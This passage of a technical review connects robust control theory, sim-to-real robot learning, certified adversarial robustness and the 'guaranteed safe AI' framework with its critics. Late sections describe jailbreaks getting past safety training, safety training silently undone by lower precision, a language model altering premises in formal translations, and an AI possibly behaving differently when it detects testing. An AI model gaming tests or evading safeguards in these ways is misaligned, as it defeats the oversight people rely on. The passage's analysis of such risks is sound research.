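In their simulations of an unstable plant with two states over five time steps, the theory's required number of samples was prohibitively large, and the disturbances were normally distributed, which violates the assumption about extremes. The formula still predicted how fast the extra cost rose with the radius. With only 50 or 100 samples, a small positive radius gave a lower true cost than radius zero, because a controller tuned exactly to so few samples fits their random variation. With many samples, every increase in the radius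 raised the true cost. A designer with plenty of data therefore has little reason to use a positive radius, unless D may change later.

Part of the performance lost to robustness comes from the shape of the set. An ordinary Wasserstein ball allows equal shifts in all directions, including those that hardly affect the controller's performance. In *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, Wu, Ning and Shi (2025) replace the distance ‖ξ − ξ′‖ with ‖Λ(ξ − ξ′)‖ and learn the matrix Λ from how well the resulting controller performs. They adjust the radius to fit Λ so that the set is still guaranteed to contain the true distribution with high probability. Their controllers outperformed standard ones in a numerical example and an inventory problem.

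Martin and Belgioioso study runs of fixed length, so their result doesn't address stability. Chen and Doerschel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies*, prove stability for a controller that plans several steps ahead and replans at every step. They allow the disturbance's distribution to change over time but require the disturbance to stay within known limits. They also prove that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step. Without that property, the controller could reach a state from which it has no valid plan.

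*Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) uses "stability" in another sense, bounding how much the optimal worst-case cost changes when the centre or radius of the ambiguity set changes. This helps a designer who estimates both from data, but it doesn't show that the loop is stable. The cost per unit of time has an upper limit, and the bound requires future costs to be discounted faster than the plant can magnify differences between states. The total cost can therefore be finite even if the state grows without limit.

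None of these results protects against an error in the plant. Chen and Doerschel, like Martin and Belgioioso, assume that the designer knows the plant's matrices exactly and is unsure only about the disturbances. An ambiguity set for the disturbances would give no guarantee against the 1% gain error that destabilizes Doyle's LQG loop. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering*, Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues (2025) do allow unknown terms in the plant's equations. They note that an ambiguity set for the state of a running system can't come from samples, because a controller gets only one sample at each moment. Instead, they add an adaptive controller that keeps the true state's distribution within a computable distance of the model's. The designer has to supply limits on the size of the unknown terms and on how fast they change with the state, and these limits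 again define a family of plants.

### When the controller changes its own data

Even a perfect estimate of D can become wrong when the designer uses it to design a new controller. The new controller takes the robot to new states, where the model's errors may be larger than in the recorded runs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies this *policy-induced shift* for controllers that use conformal prediction.

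*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose an engineer records the largest model error in each of 99 runs. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that it will not exceed the 90th smallest recorded error. The engineer can use this value as a safety margin r and have the controller override any command that could take the system out of the safe region if the model is wrong by up to r.

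The difficulty is that r, the bound on the model error, depends on the runs, the runs depend on the controller, and the controller depends on r. In the paper's example, the model is dx/dt = u, the real plant is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, and the safe region is x ≥ 0, so the model has the sign of the actuator wrong. All the recorded runs start with x between 0 and 1 and use the constant command u = −0.3. This makes the real x rise, away from the boundary, so every run is safe. The 90% bound is r = 1.34.

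According to the model, u = −0.3 lowers x, so the new controller overrides it and commands at least +0.84 while x is between 0 and 1. But in the real plant, a positive command lowers x. Every run now leaves the safe region within two seconds and has a model error above 1.34, the bound that was correct for the old controller.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair this by changing the margin gradually and collecting new runs after each change. Let q be the error bound measured with the current margin r, and let κ limit how much the model error can change per unit change in the margin. The next margin r′ must satisfy

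r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

If r = 1, q = 0.6 and κ = 0.25, the smallest valid r′ is 0.68. The extra 0.08 covers any increase in error that changing the controller could cause. With confidence 1 − δ over the recorded runs, the next controller keeps the robot safe in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new runs. To get this confidence, the engineer has to take q from slightly higher in the ranking of errors. With 1,000 runs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, q is the 948th smallest error instead of roughly the 900th.

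The method's weak point is κ. The engineer can derive it from limits on how sharply the plant, the model and the controller respond to changes, but the derived value grows exponentially with the length of a run. The explicit formula for r′ requires κ below 1, and the proof that the margins settle down requires κ below 1/3. The method also covers only shifts that the controller causes, so the guarantee no longer holds if, for example, the floor becomes slippery between one set of runs and the next.

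### Training on random simulators

Domain randomization starts from a distribution that the designer makes up. Loquercio describes the usual procedure in *A Gentle Intro to Sim-to-Real*, a lecture for a robotics course. The designer lists the uncertain parameters that matter for the task, such as masses, friction, sensor delay or lighting, and gives each a range. If nothing else is known, the simulator draws each parameter uniformly from its range at the start of each run. Training then maximizes the policy's average reward, whereas robust control would maximize its worst-case reward.

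Minimizing the average cost can produce an unstable loop, as the two-plant example showed, when training runs are too short. With the sum ending at t = 5, the best gain is 1.34. It first exceeds 1.5, the lower limit for stabilizing both plants, when the sum runs to t = 13. With an infinite sum, any gain that fails to stabilize either plant has an infinite average cost, and the best gain is 1.55. This gain barely stabilizes the rare plant, where x shrinks by 5% per step. A rarer plant requires longer runs. If a = 2.5 occurs once in 1,000 runs, the sum has to reach t = 42, and if it occurs once in a million, t = 1,333. A worst-case objective gives k = 1.75 for any run length and any positive probability of the rare plant.

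The simulator must also draw the rare plant. A random sample of 100 plants would miss it more than a third of the time, and training longer on the same sample wouldn't help.

Theory for linear plants usually makes stability part of the problem definition. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) defines the best controller as the one with the lowest average LQR cost among gains that stabilize *every* plant the distribution can produce, and assumes that such a gain exists. The assumption holds if the plants are similar enough. For the unstable plant whose actuator may be wired either way round, no such gain exists, whatever the distribution.

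*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares randomizing around a plant estimated from data with treating the estimate as exact and with robust control. With a well-chosen distribution and enough data, the excess cost of randomization falls at the best possible rate, the same rate as when the designer treats the estimate as exact. With little data, robust control performs better because it can stabilize the plant even when the estimates are crude. The case for a worst-case design is therefore strongest when the model is poor.

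A policy with memory can achieve a much lower average cost than the fixed gain used so far. In the two-plant example, x(1) equals the plant parameter a minus the first gain, so the policy can compute a after one step, then set its gain equal to a and bring x to zero. With the best first gain, 1.015, the average cost falls from 1.26 to 1.02. Both plants are now stable, even though the designer minimized an average over six time steps.

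Loquercio thinks domain randomization works in practice because the policy learns to estimate what matters from its recent experience and adjust. He doubts the popular explanation, that a wide enough range of simulator parameters will include the real world, because a simulator can get contact forces wrong whatever its parameters, and because the chance of drawing anything close to reality from very wide ranges is almost zero. His opinion fits the record of Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method that trains a network to infer a short summary of the plant from recent states and actions. Its robots walked on sand, stairs and foliage that the simulator had not included. Such a policy is a form of adaptive control, so it may also be vulnerable to the dangers of adapting when the model neglects some of the plant's dynamics.

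### Transfer to real robots

The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2017 system that learned to locate objects from synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm without training on any real images. Later work randomized the physics, widening the ranges as the policy improved, and led to a robot hand that turned a Rubik's Cube. In 2018, however, random dynamics alone were not enough for a four-legged robot. The engineers first had to model the motors more accurately, then randomize only what remained uncertain.

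Recent papers on humanoid robots report many successful transfers but few controlled trials. *AGILE* (2026) transferred five tasks to hardware, including standing up and dancing, and validated them with demonstrations instead of success rates. Recent results that include a comparison on the real robot are among the most informative.

*Zero-HLM* (2026) trained policies that walk to a table and handle objects. In the standard setting, policies trained on 100 simulated demonstrations completed 43.3% of the tasks, about as many as policies trained on 100 real ones. The researchers then changed the robot's starting point, the table's position or the objects and goals. A policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations with more variety succeeded in 69% of 100 trials, against 23% for the policy trained on 100 real ones, a gap far too large to be chance. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect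 of the simulated data's variety from the effect of its amount, and the better policy still failed in 31% of trials, which is far from reliable.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) shows that the benefit of domain randomization can end abruptly. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, but the robot fell with every one of them on a gym mat 6 cm thick. Policies also trained with joint torque perturbations crossed the mat every time.

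A soft mat differs from a hard floor in more than its friction coefficient. Course slides from Stanford (2026) distinguish parametric mismatches, such as a wrong mass or friction, from non-parametric ones, such as complex aerodynamics or tyre behaviour. Robust control similarly distinguishes uncertain coefficients from an unknown block Δ that represents neglected dynamics. The torque perturbations resemble such a block, since the designer doesn't have to assume a particular cause of the error. The experiment suggests that perturbing torques covers unexpected conditions that randomizing parameters does not, although it tested only one robot on one mat.

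Randomizing the wrong parameter can be worse than randomizing none. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports ten alternating trials of three walking policies on uneven ground in a facility that imitates the Moon's surface. The policy trained on random slopes and the one trained without randomization both did well, but the robot fell in some of the trials with the policy trained on random friction. Ten trials are too few to rank the policies, but they show that a policy can transfer without randomization.

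Two other results show why a test in simulation can't establish whether the simulated variation matches reality. *VLK* (2026) reports that random lighting and camera positions raised a humanoid's walking success from 41% to 90%. The test was also in simulation, with the same two kinds of variation, so it shows that the policy learned to cope with them but not that they resemble conditions in a real room. *BFM-Zero* (2025) measured how closely a humanoid followed six recorded motions. Random dynamics in the simulator raised the average error by about 4%, from 0.78 to 0.80. On the real robot the error was 1.14, 47% higher than in the simulator without random dynamics. The researchers attribute part of this gap to the real robot's random starting pose and consider the difference of 0.0117 radians per joint acceptable.

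### Recht's objections

Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, a post about one of his lectures, doubts that any of this amounts to robustness. He asks what it means to sample a surface's friction coefficient and what the right distribution would be. A real floor has a particular friction that was not drawn from a uniform distribution, so a good average over that distribution need not correspond to any success rate in real buildings.

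Recht also explains why engineers use ranges. A robot usually runs with its low-level controllers switched on, and measurements of a closed loop may not determine the plant. For example, if x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) and u = −kx, the data determine only a − bk. The plants a = 1, b = 0.8 and a = 1.2, b = 1 behave identically when k = 1, but only the first is stable when k = 2.4. Recht's conclusion that the parameters can't be identified in closed loop is too strong, because an engineer can tell these two plants apart by adding a test signal to u. But where such tests are unsafe or expensive, the engineer has only a range.

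Recht's next objection is that training fits the quirks of the simulator, and results from real robots support this. *AGILE* lists among its main failures motors and contact forces that were simulated inaccurately, and aggressive policies whose movements real motors couldn't follow. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid learned a gait with stiff ankles that caused no trouble in simulation, but the real robot stumbled whenever a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The engineers corrected this by adding random roughness to the simulated ground. Recht describes this cycle of deploying, finding the failure, patching the simulator and training again. It works for failures that have already happened, on robots that can fall without serious harm.

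The last objection, which Recht illustrates with μ, is that tests with independent errors can miss failures that related errors cause. Domain randomization varies many parameters at once, but the usual simulator draws them independently, which can make a common failure look extremely rare. One partial remedy, Loquercio says, is to draw only physically plausible combinations, so that a heavy drone doesn't get tiny propellers. In one drone project, this also helped the policy beyond its training range. He says nobody knows how to write such rules for something as complicated as a robot hand.

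Experiments show that the method is useful, which Recht had questioned. Robots trained this way walk and handle objects, often without any real-world training data, and policies that adapt may work even when the assumed distribution of friction is wrong. But his concern about guarantees remains, because none of these experiments gives a reason to expect success on a new kind of floor, and the gym mat result is a reason to doubt it.

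### Adding a few real trials

A guarantee about a real robot requires real trials, which are expensive. If the robot succeeds in 24 of 30 trials, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 61% to 92%. A simulator could supply a million more trials, but its results may not match the real robot's.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes two earlier ways of combining simulated and real trials. One assumes a limit on the difference between simulation and reality and widens the interval to allow for it, so the certificate is only as reliable as that assumption. The other repeats each real trial in the simulator, with the same object in the same position. If the simulated success rate is 80% and the real robot does 5 percentage points worse in the matched pairs, the corrected estimate is 75%. The estimate is precise when the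 difference varies little from pair to pair, but matching the trials can be difficult or impossible.

Chen and Weng's method needs neither. It tests every candidate value m for the true success rate by betting against it. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each real trial multiplies it by

1 + λ(y − m),

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The gambler must choose the stake λ before seeing the result. If m is the true rate, such bets are fair whatever the stakes, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore discard any m against which the wealth reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval.

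The simulators only set the stakes. Suppose the robot succeeds in every trial and the tester wants to rule out m = 70%. In the basic version of the formula, a simulator that predicts 85% success gives a stake of 1, so each success multiplies the wealth by 1.3, and 12 successes are enough. One that predicts 75% gives a stake of 0.26, and 40 successes are needed. One that predicts 55% gives a negative stake, so the wealth shrinks with every success and 70% stays in the interval. The interval is valid in all three cases because only real results change the wealth, but a bad simulator makes it wider. The full method uses many simulators at once and gives more weight to those that predict the real results best.

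The guarantee also holds at every moment, so the tester may look at the results as they arrive and stop early. Chen and Weng tried the method on synthetic data and on tests of a humanoid, a wheeled robot with an arm, and a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum to test its balance. The intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of other methods with valid coverage, and 32% narrower with at most 30 real trials.

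The real trials still have to be independent draws from the conditions in which the robot will work. The humanoid fell on the mat under policies that could have received a good certificate from trials on the laboratory floor.

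## Applying the definition to AI models

The definition of robustness requires a system, a property and a set of conditions, but not a plant or feedback, so an AI model can be the system if someone specifies the property and the conditions. This is fairly easy for an image classifier. The property is that the label stays the same, and the conditions are small changes to the image. It is harder for a language model that gives advice, because nobody has a formal statement of "gives no harmful advice" and there is no natural measure of how far apart two prompts are. A software agent that sends emails and moves money also acts on people and companies, and nobody has an equation for them like the one for the motor.

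### Certified labels

Changes too small for a person to see can make a classifier give an image a different label. Researchers call such altered images *adversarial examples*. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter write in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that most early defences worked against known attacks but failed against stronger ones.

A *certificate* instead rules out every attack up to a given size. A classifier F is certifiably robust at an image x with radius r if there is a proof that

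F(x + δ) = F(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < r.

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the model labels correctly, with a proof that the label stays the same throughout the ball.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both this figure and the accuracy under a standard set of attacks. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two, much as μ lies between an upper bound from a proof and a lower bound from a search for a destabilizing Δ.

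### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter start with any classifier f and build a new one, g. To label an image, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, many times over, and returns the label that f gives most often. If f labels a fraction p of the noisy copies "dog", and p is above one half, then g returns "dog" for every image within a distance of

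r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst f. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ too. Among all classifiers that label a fraction p of the original cloud "dog", the one that loses most from the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. After the shift it still labels a fraction

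Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the copies "dog". In the example, a shift of size 1 leaves at least 63%. The fraction stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

This worst classifier is consistent with p, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, though a particular network may tolerate much larger perturbations. The small-gain test is exact in the same sense when the designer knows only the size of Δ. The proof uses nothing about f except p, so it applies to networks of any size.

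It is impossible to compute p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from samples. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. If 9,900 of the copies get the same label, allowing for sampling error lowers the certified radius for σ = 0.5 from 1.16 to about 1.11. If all of them do, the no-failures rule gives a p of at least 99.93% and a radius of 1.60, the largest that this many samples can support. The guarantee therefore covers the worst-case change to the image within the certified radius, but it is probabilistic because the noise is sampled.

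### What the ball leaves out

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening all of them by one level out of 255, which nobody would notice, is a change of size 1.52, outside the radius of 1.16. Raising a single value from its minimum to its maximum is a change of size 1, which is within the radius. If neighbouring values typically differ by ten levels, shifting the image sideways by one pixel is a change of size about 15, far outside the radius.

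Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) also note in *Position* that such balls are unlikely to cover rotations and translations. A designer can define separate sets for rotation, brightness or fog, but has to think of each one in advance and may miss one, as the designer in the motor example forgot delay. Control engineers can at least measure many hard disk drives and derive a weight from the spread.

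Cullen and colleagues also point out that a certificate doesn't show that the label is right. A classifier that gives every image the same label gets a certificate for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate for the wrong label. Certified accuracy avoids this problem in tests by counting only correct labels, but in use nobody knows the correct label. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security", especially if users drop other protections because of them. This criticism is fair for security, but it doesn't affect the mathematics, since the theorem guarantees only that the label stays the same.

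### Certification in 2025 and 2026

The usual large test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) bounds the network's *Lipschitz constant* K instead of using smoothing. K is the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. For two classes, with the sign of f(x) as the label, the certified radius is |f(x)|/K. K is at most the product of the layers' constants, just as the gain of systems in series is at most the product of their gains. This bound can be very loose, since ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give about 58 even if the true value is close to 1. *LipNeXt* therefore uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, so that the bound for the whole network is 1.

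| Method | Guarantee | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | Probabilistic | 57% | 37% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | Probabilistic | 79% | 64% |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | Deterministic | 41% | 22% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, and train the classifier on the denoiser's worst errors. They certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the true figure behind the 64% could easily be anywhere from 54% to 73%. At radius 3, their certified accuracy is 29%. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion-based methods but doesn't match their certified accuracy on ImageNet.

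The deterministic certificates need no sampling. Hu and colleagues obtained them for networks with up to 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million, so size alone no longer prevents certification. However, the network with the deterministic guarantee is less accurate and mislabels most of the unchanged images.

### Prompts instead of pixels

Text has no obvious equivalent of the ball, so researchers choose a set of changes for each purpose. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies language models against synonym substitutions. It reports that earlier methods gave loose certificates because they didn't check whether the altered text still meant the same, and that they needed a lot of computation because they relied on repeated sampling.

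Another set consists of *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), the first formal certificate against them was SmoothLLM, which adapts randomized smoothing to prompts. SmoothLLM assumes that enough random change to a prompt reliably stops an attack from working. The 2025 paper replaces this with a more realistic, probabilistic assumption. Both guarantees are weaker than the one for images, which limits the size of the attacker's change but assumes nothing about how the attack works.

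*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) instead considers random changes to a prompt that keep its meaning. These changes shift the average output of a model's internal modules. Correcting this shift without retraining recovers much of the lost performance and strengthens the robustness certificates. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) considers tampering with the training data and gives the first certificates for generated text, including the commands an agent uses to operate other software.

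Like the image certificates, the synonym certificates establish only a narrow property. They can show that a model's answer stays the same when the wording of the input changes, but not that the answer is harmless.

### Pass rates and chosen inputs

Most evidence about language models and agents comes from tests on sampled tasks. As with sampled plants, a run of passes bounds the failure rate only on the distribution the tasks came from. It gives no bound for a user whose tasks come from a different distribution, or for an attacker who searches for the rare input that causes a failure.

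Even without an attacker, a low failure rate may still be too high. In *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals*, a lecture for a machine-learning class at MIT, Parrilo (2019) pointed out that a 99.9% success rate would mean 90 plane crashes a day in the United States, which has about 90,000 daily flights.

Average performance is a poor guide to how a model will perform under attack. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, although its developers had tested it for months. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* cites findings that attacks spread over a whole conversation succeed up to 32 percentage points more often. For image classifiers, proofs can set a minimum accuracy under attack. Hedayatnia and colleagues' accuracy of 79% can't fall below 64% on the same images under any change smaller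 than 1, apart from the small chance that some certificates are wrong. Models that produce open-ended text usually have no such guarantee. Testers can show that an attack works, but when they find none, a better attacker may still succeed.

The conditions that matter also include changes to the model itself. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* mentions that storing a language model's intermediate results at lower numerical precision can silently undo its safety training. Keel and Bhattacharyya's controllers similarly failed when their own coefficients changed slightly.

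Dalrymple and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate what testing can establish. They write that after a million miles without an intervention, the failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is optimistic, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of passing the same test. With 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below three per million miles. They add that the cars may change the distribution, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around them. A capable AI system could also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which would make the test inputs unrepresentative however many there were.

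### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a three-part framework for going beyond the tested distribution. It is the closest analogue of robust control for AI in general.

| Part | What it does | Counterpart in robust control |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain | Nominal model and uncertainty set |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | Stability or a performance bound |
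| Verifier | Proves that the specification holds in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't | Small-gain or μ test |

The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so the AI system can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Tests with domain randomization are at level 3, and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee.

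People are too complicated to predict, so the world model can list a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier has to check the specification for all of these behaviours, as a robust controller has to stabilize every plant in the family. If the model also has a small probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%, and raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001.

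Writing the specification is routine for a controller that must keep a drone inside a safe region, and manageable for an AI that translates programs from C to Rust. The translated program must do the same thing as the original and lack certain security flaws, and the world model covers only the allowed inputs and what an attacker can do. Harmful advice from a chatbot is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the user's situation, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute may match human judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a powerful system optimizes for it.

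### Is the world model good enough?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather examine the specific threats directly, and also argues that even a small model of a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, also doubts that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats.

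Steve Omohundro, who co-authored the framework, suggests an answer to the point about size. The AI system would deliver a proof with each solution, and a simple program, the *gatekeeper*, would check the proof before letting the solution through. Nobody would then have to analyse the network. But the proof would still refer to a world model, so the main objection remains.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The second argument is weak, because a feedback controller can reach its target with a poor model by correcting errors as they appear, and an AI system could do the same.

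A better reply, from Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, is that the model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. A monitor can compare the model with incoming data and switch to a simpler backup controller when they don't match. It is then enough to prove that the main controller keeps the system in states from which the backup can recover. Ammann's example of a useful simplified model is a table-tennis robot's simulator, which represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulator was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no certified error bound, so it shows that a simple model can be useful but not that it can be sound.

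Hatfield-Dodds replied in a comment that useful, sound models of this kind are not feasible, and that a monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second claim is mistaken, because a guarantee in robust control holds only if the plant belongs to the family, and a monitor can detect that it doesn't. The doubt about feasibility is more serious, because a family can be so large that nothing can be proven safe for every member. For example, if the model allows a person to react to a message in any way, no message can be proven harmless. Another commenter asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, and Ammann's post doesn't provide one. The post concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well.

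A dispute about DNA synthesis machines shows how much the difficulty of a proof can depend on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the machine only has to prove that a sequence is on a list approved by a safety board. That is feasible, but the board still has to decide without a proof which sequences are safe.

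AI systems can help write specifications, though this adds a new source of error. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two language models on translating 303 reasoning problems into formal logic. A proof checker guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original. Another language model judged the translations and missed at least one changed premise.

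*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves a limit that a better world model would not remove. The paper defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, and as trusted if people assume it is safe. For any system that is both, there are problems that a human can easily solve, with a proof, but the system can't. The proof resembles Turing's argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. The result depends on these strict definitions, and the paper acknowledges that real deployments may use looser ones.

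### Progress since 2025

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, but says that sound abstractions of physical laws are still hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models whose error they can measure. A proven bound on that error would serve as the weight W in the small-gain test, but average accuracy would not be enough. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe, because errors can spread through planning and action. The two plants with nearly identical step responses are a simple example from control theory, since only one of them was stable under feedback.

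ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work on the framework since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. In November 2025 it cancelled a plan to develop specialized AI for the programme, because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It also extended the programme's tools beyond the control of physical systems to software and hardware. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million saved into those tools and says that international agreement on gatekeepers for powerful AI has become less likely.

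The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where the world model is largely a description of a computer. An earlier American programme showed that verification can work here. Its verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, among them a manned helicopter. The difficulty was that the work of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that AI coding agents will reduce this work, but says that verification can't eliminate all risks.

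### Control theorists on learned systems

Parrilo ended the 2019 lecture by asking how engineers will convince themselves that a deployed learning system works, whether by theorems or by extensive simulation. The question is still open. In *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht contrasts the approaches of AI researchers and control theorists and finds neither satisfactory. AI researchers build first, patch faults as they appear and expect systems to become more robust as they become more capable, while control theorists want the mathematics before anyone builds anything.

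Hovakimyan (2026), in *Ontological Robustness for Certification of Layered Autonomy Architectures*, a seminar at Princeton, addresses the narrower problem that engineers assess an autonomous vehicle's perception, planning and control layers in different terms. The planner uses probabilities and often distributionally robust methods, while the controller below it may have only a gain margin and a delay margin. If the planner requires the probability that the vehicle will stray half a metre from its path, a delay margin doesn't provide it.

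Hovakimyan's solution is to derive distributional guarantees for a deterministic *L1 adaptive* controller, which adapts quickly but filters its corrections so that they don't excite high-frequency dynamics left out of the model. Any planner that works with probabilities can use these guarantees directly. Hovakimyan presents the combination as a foundation for certifying vehicles with learned parts. A complete certificate would also have to cover perception, because a controller that follows the planned path accurately will still hit an obstacle on that path if the camera network fails to detect it.
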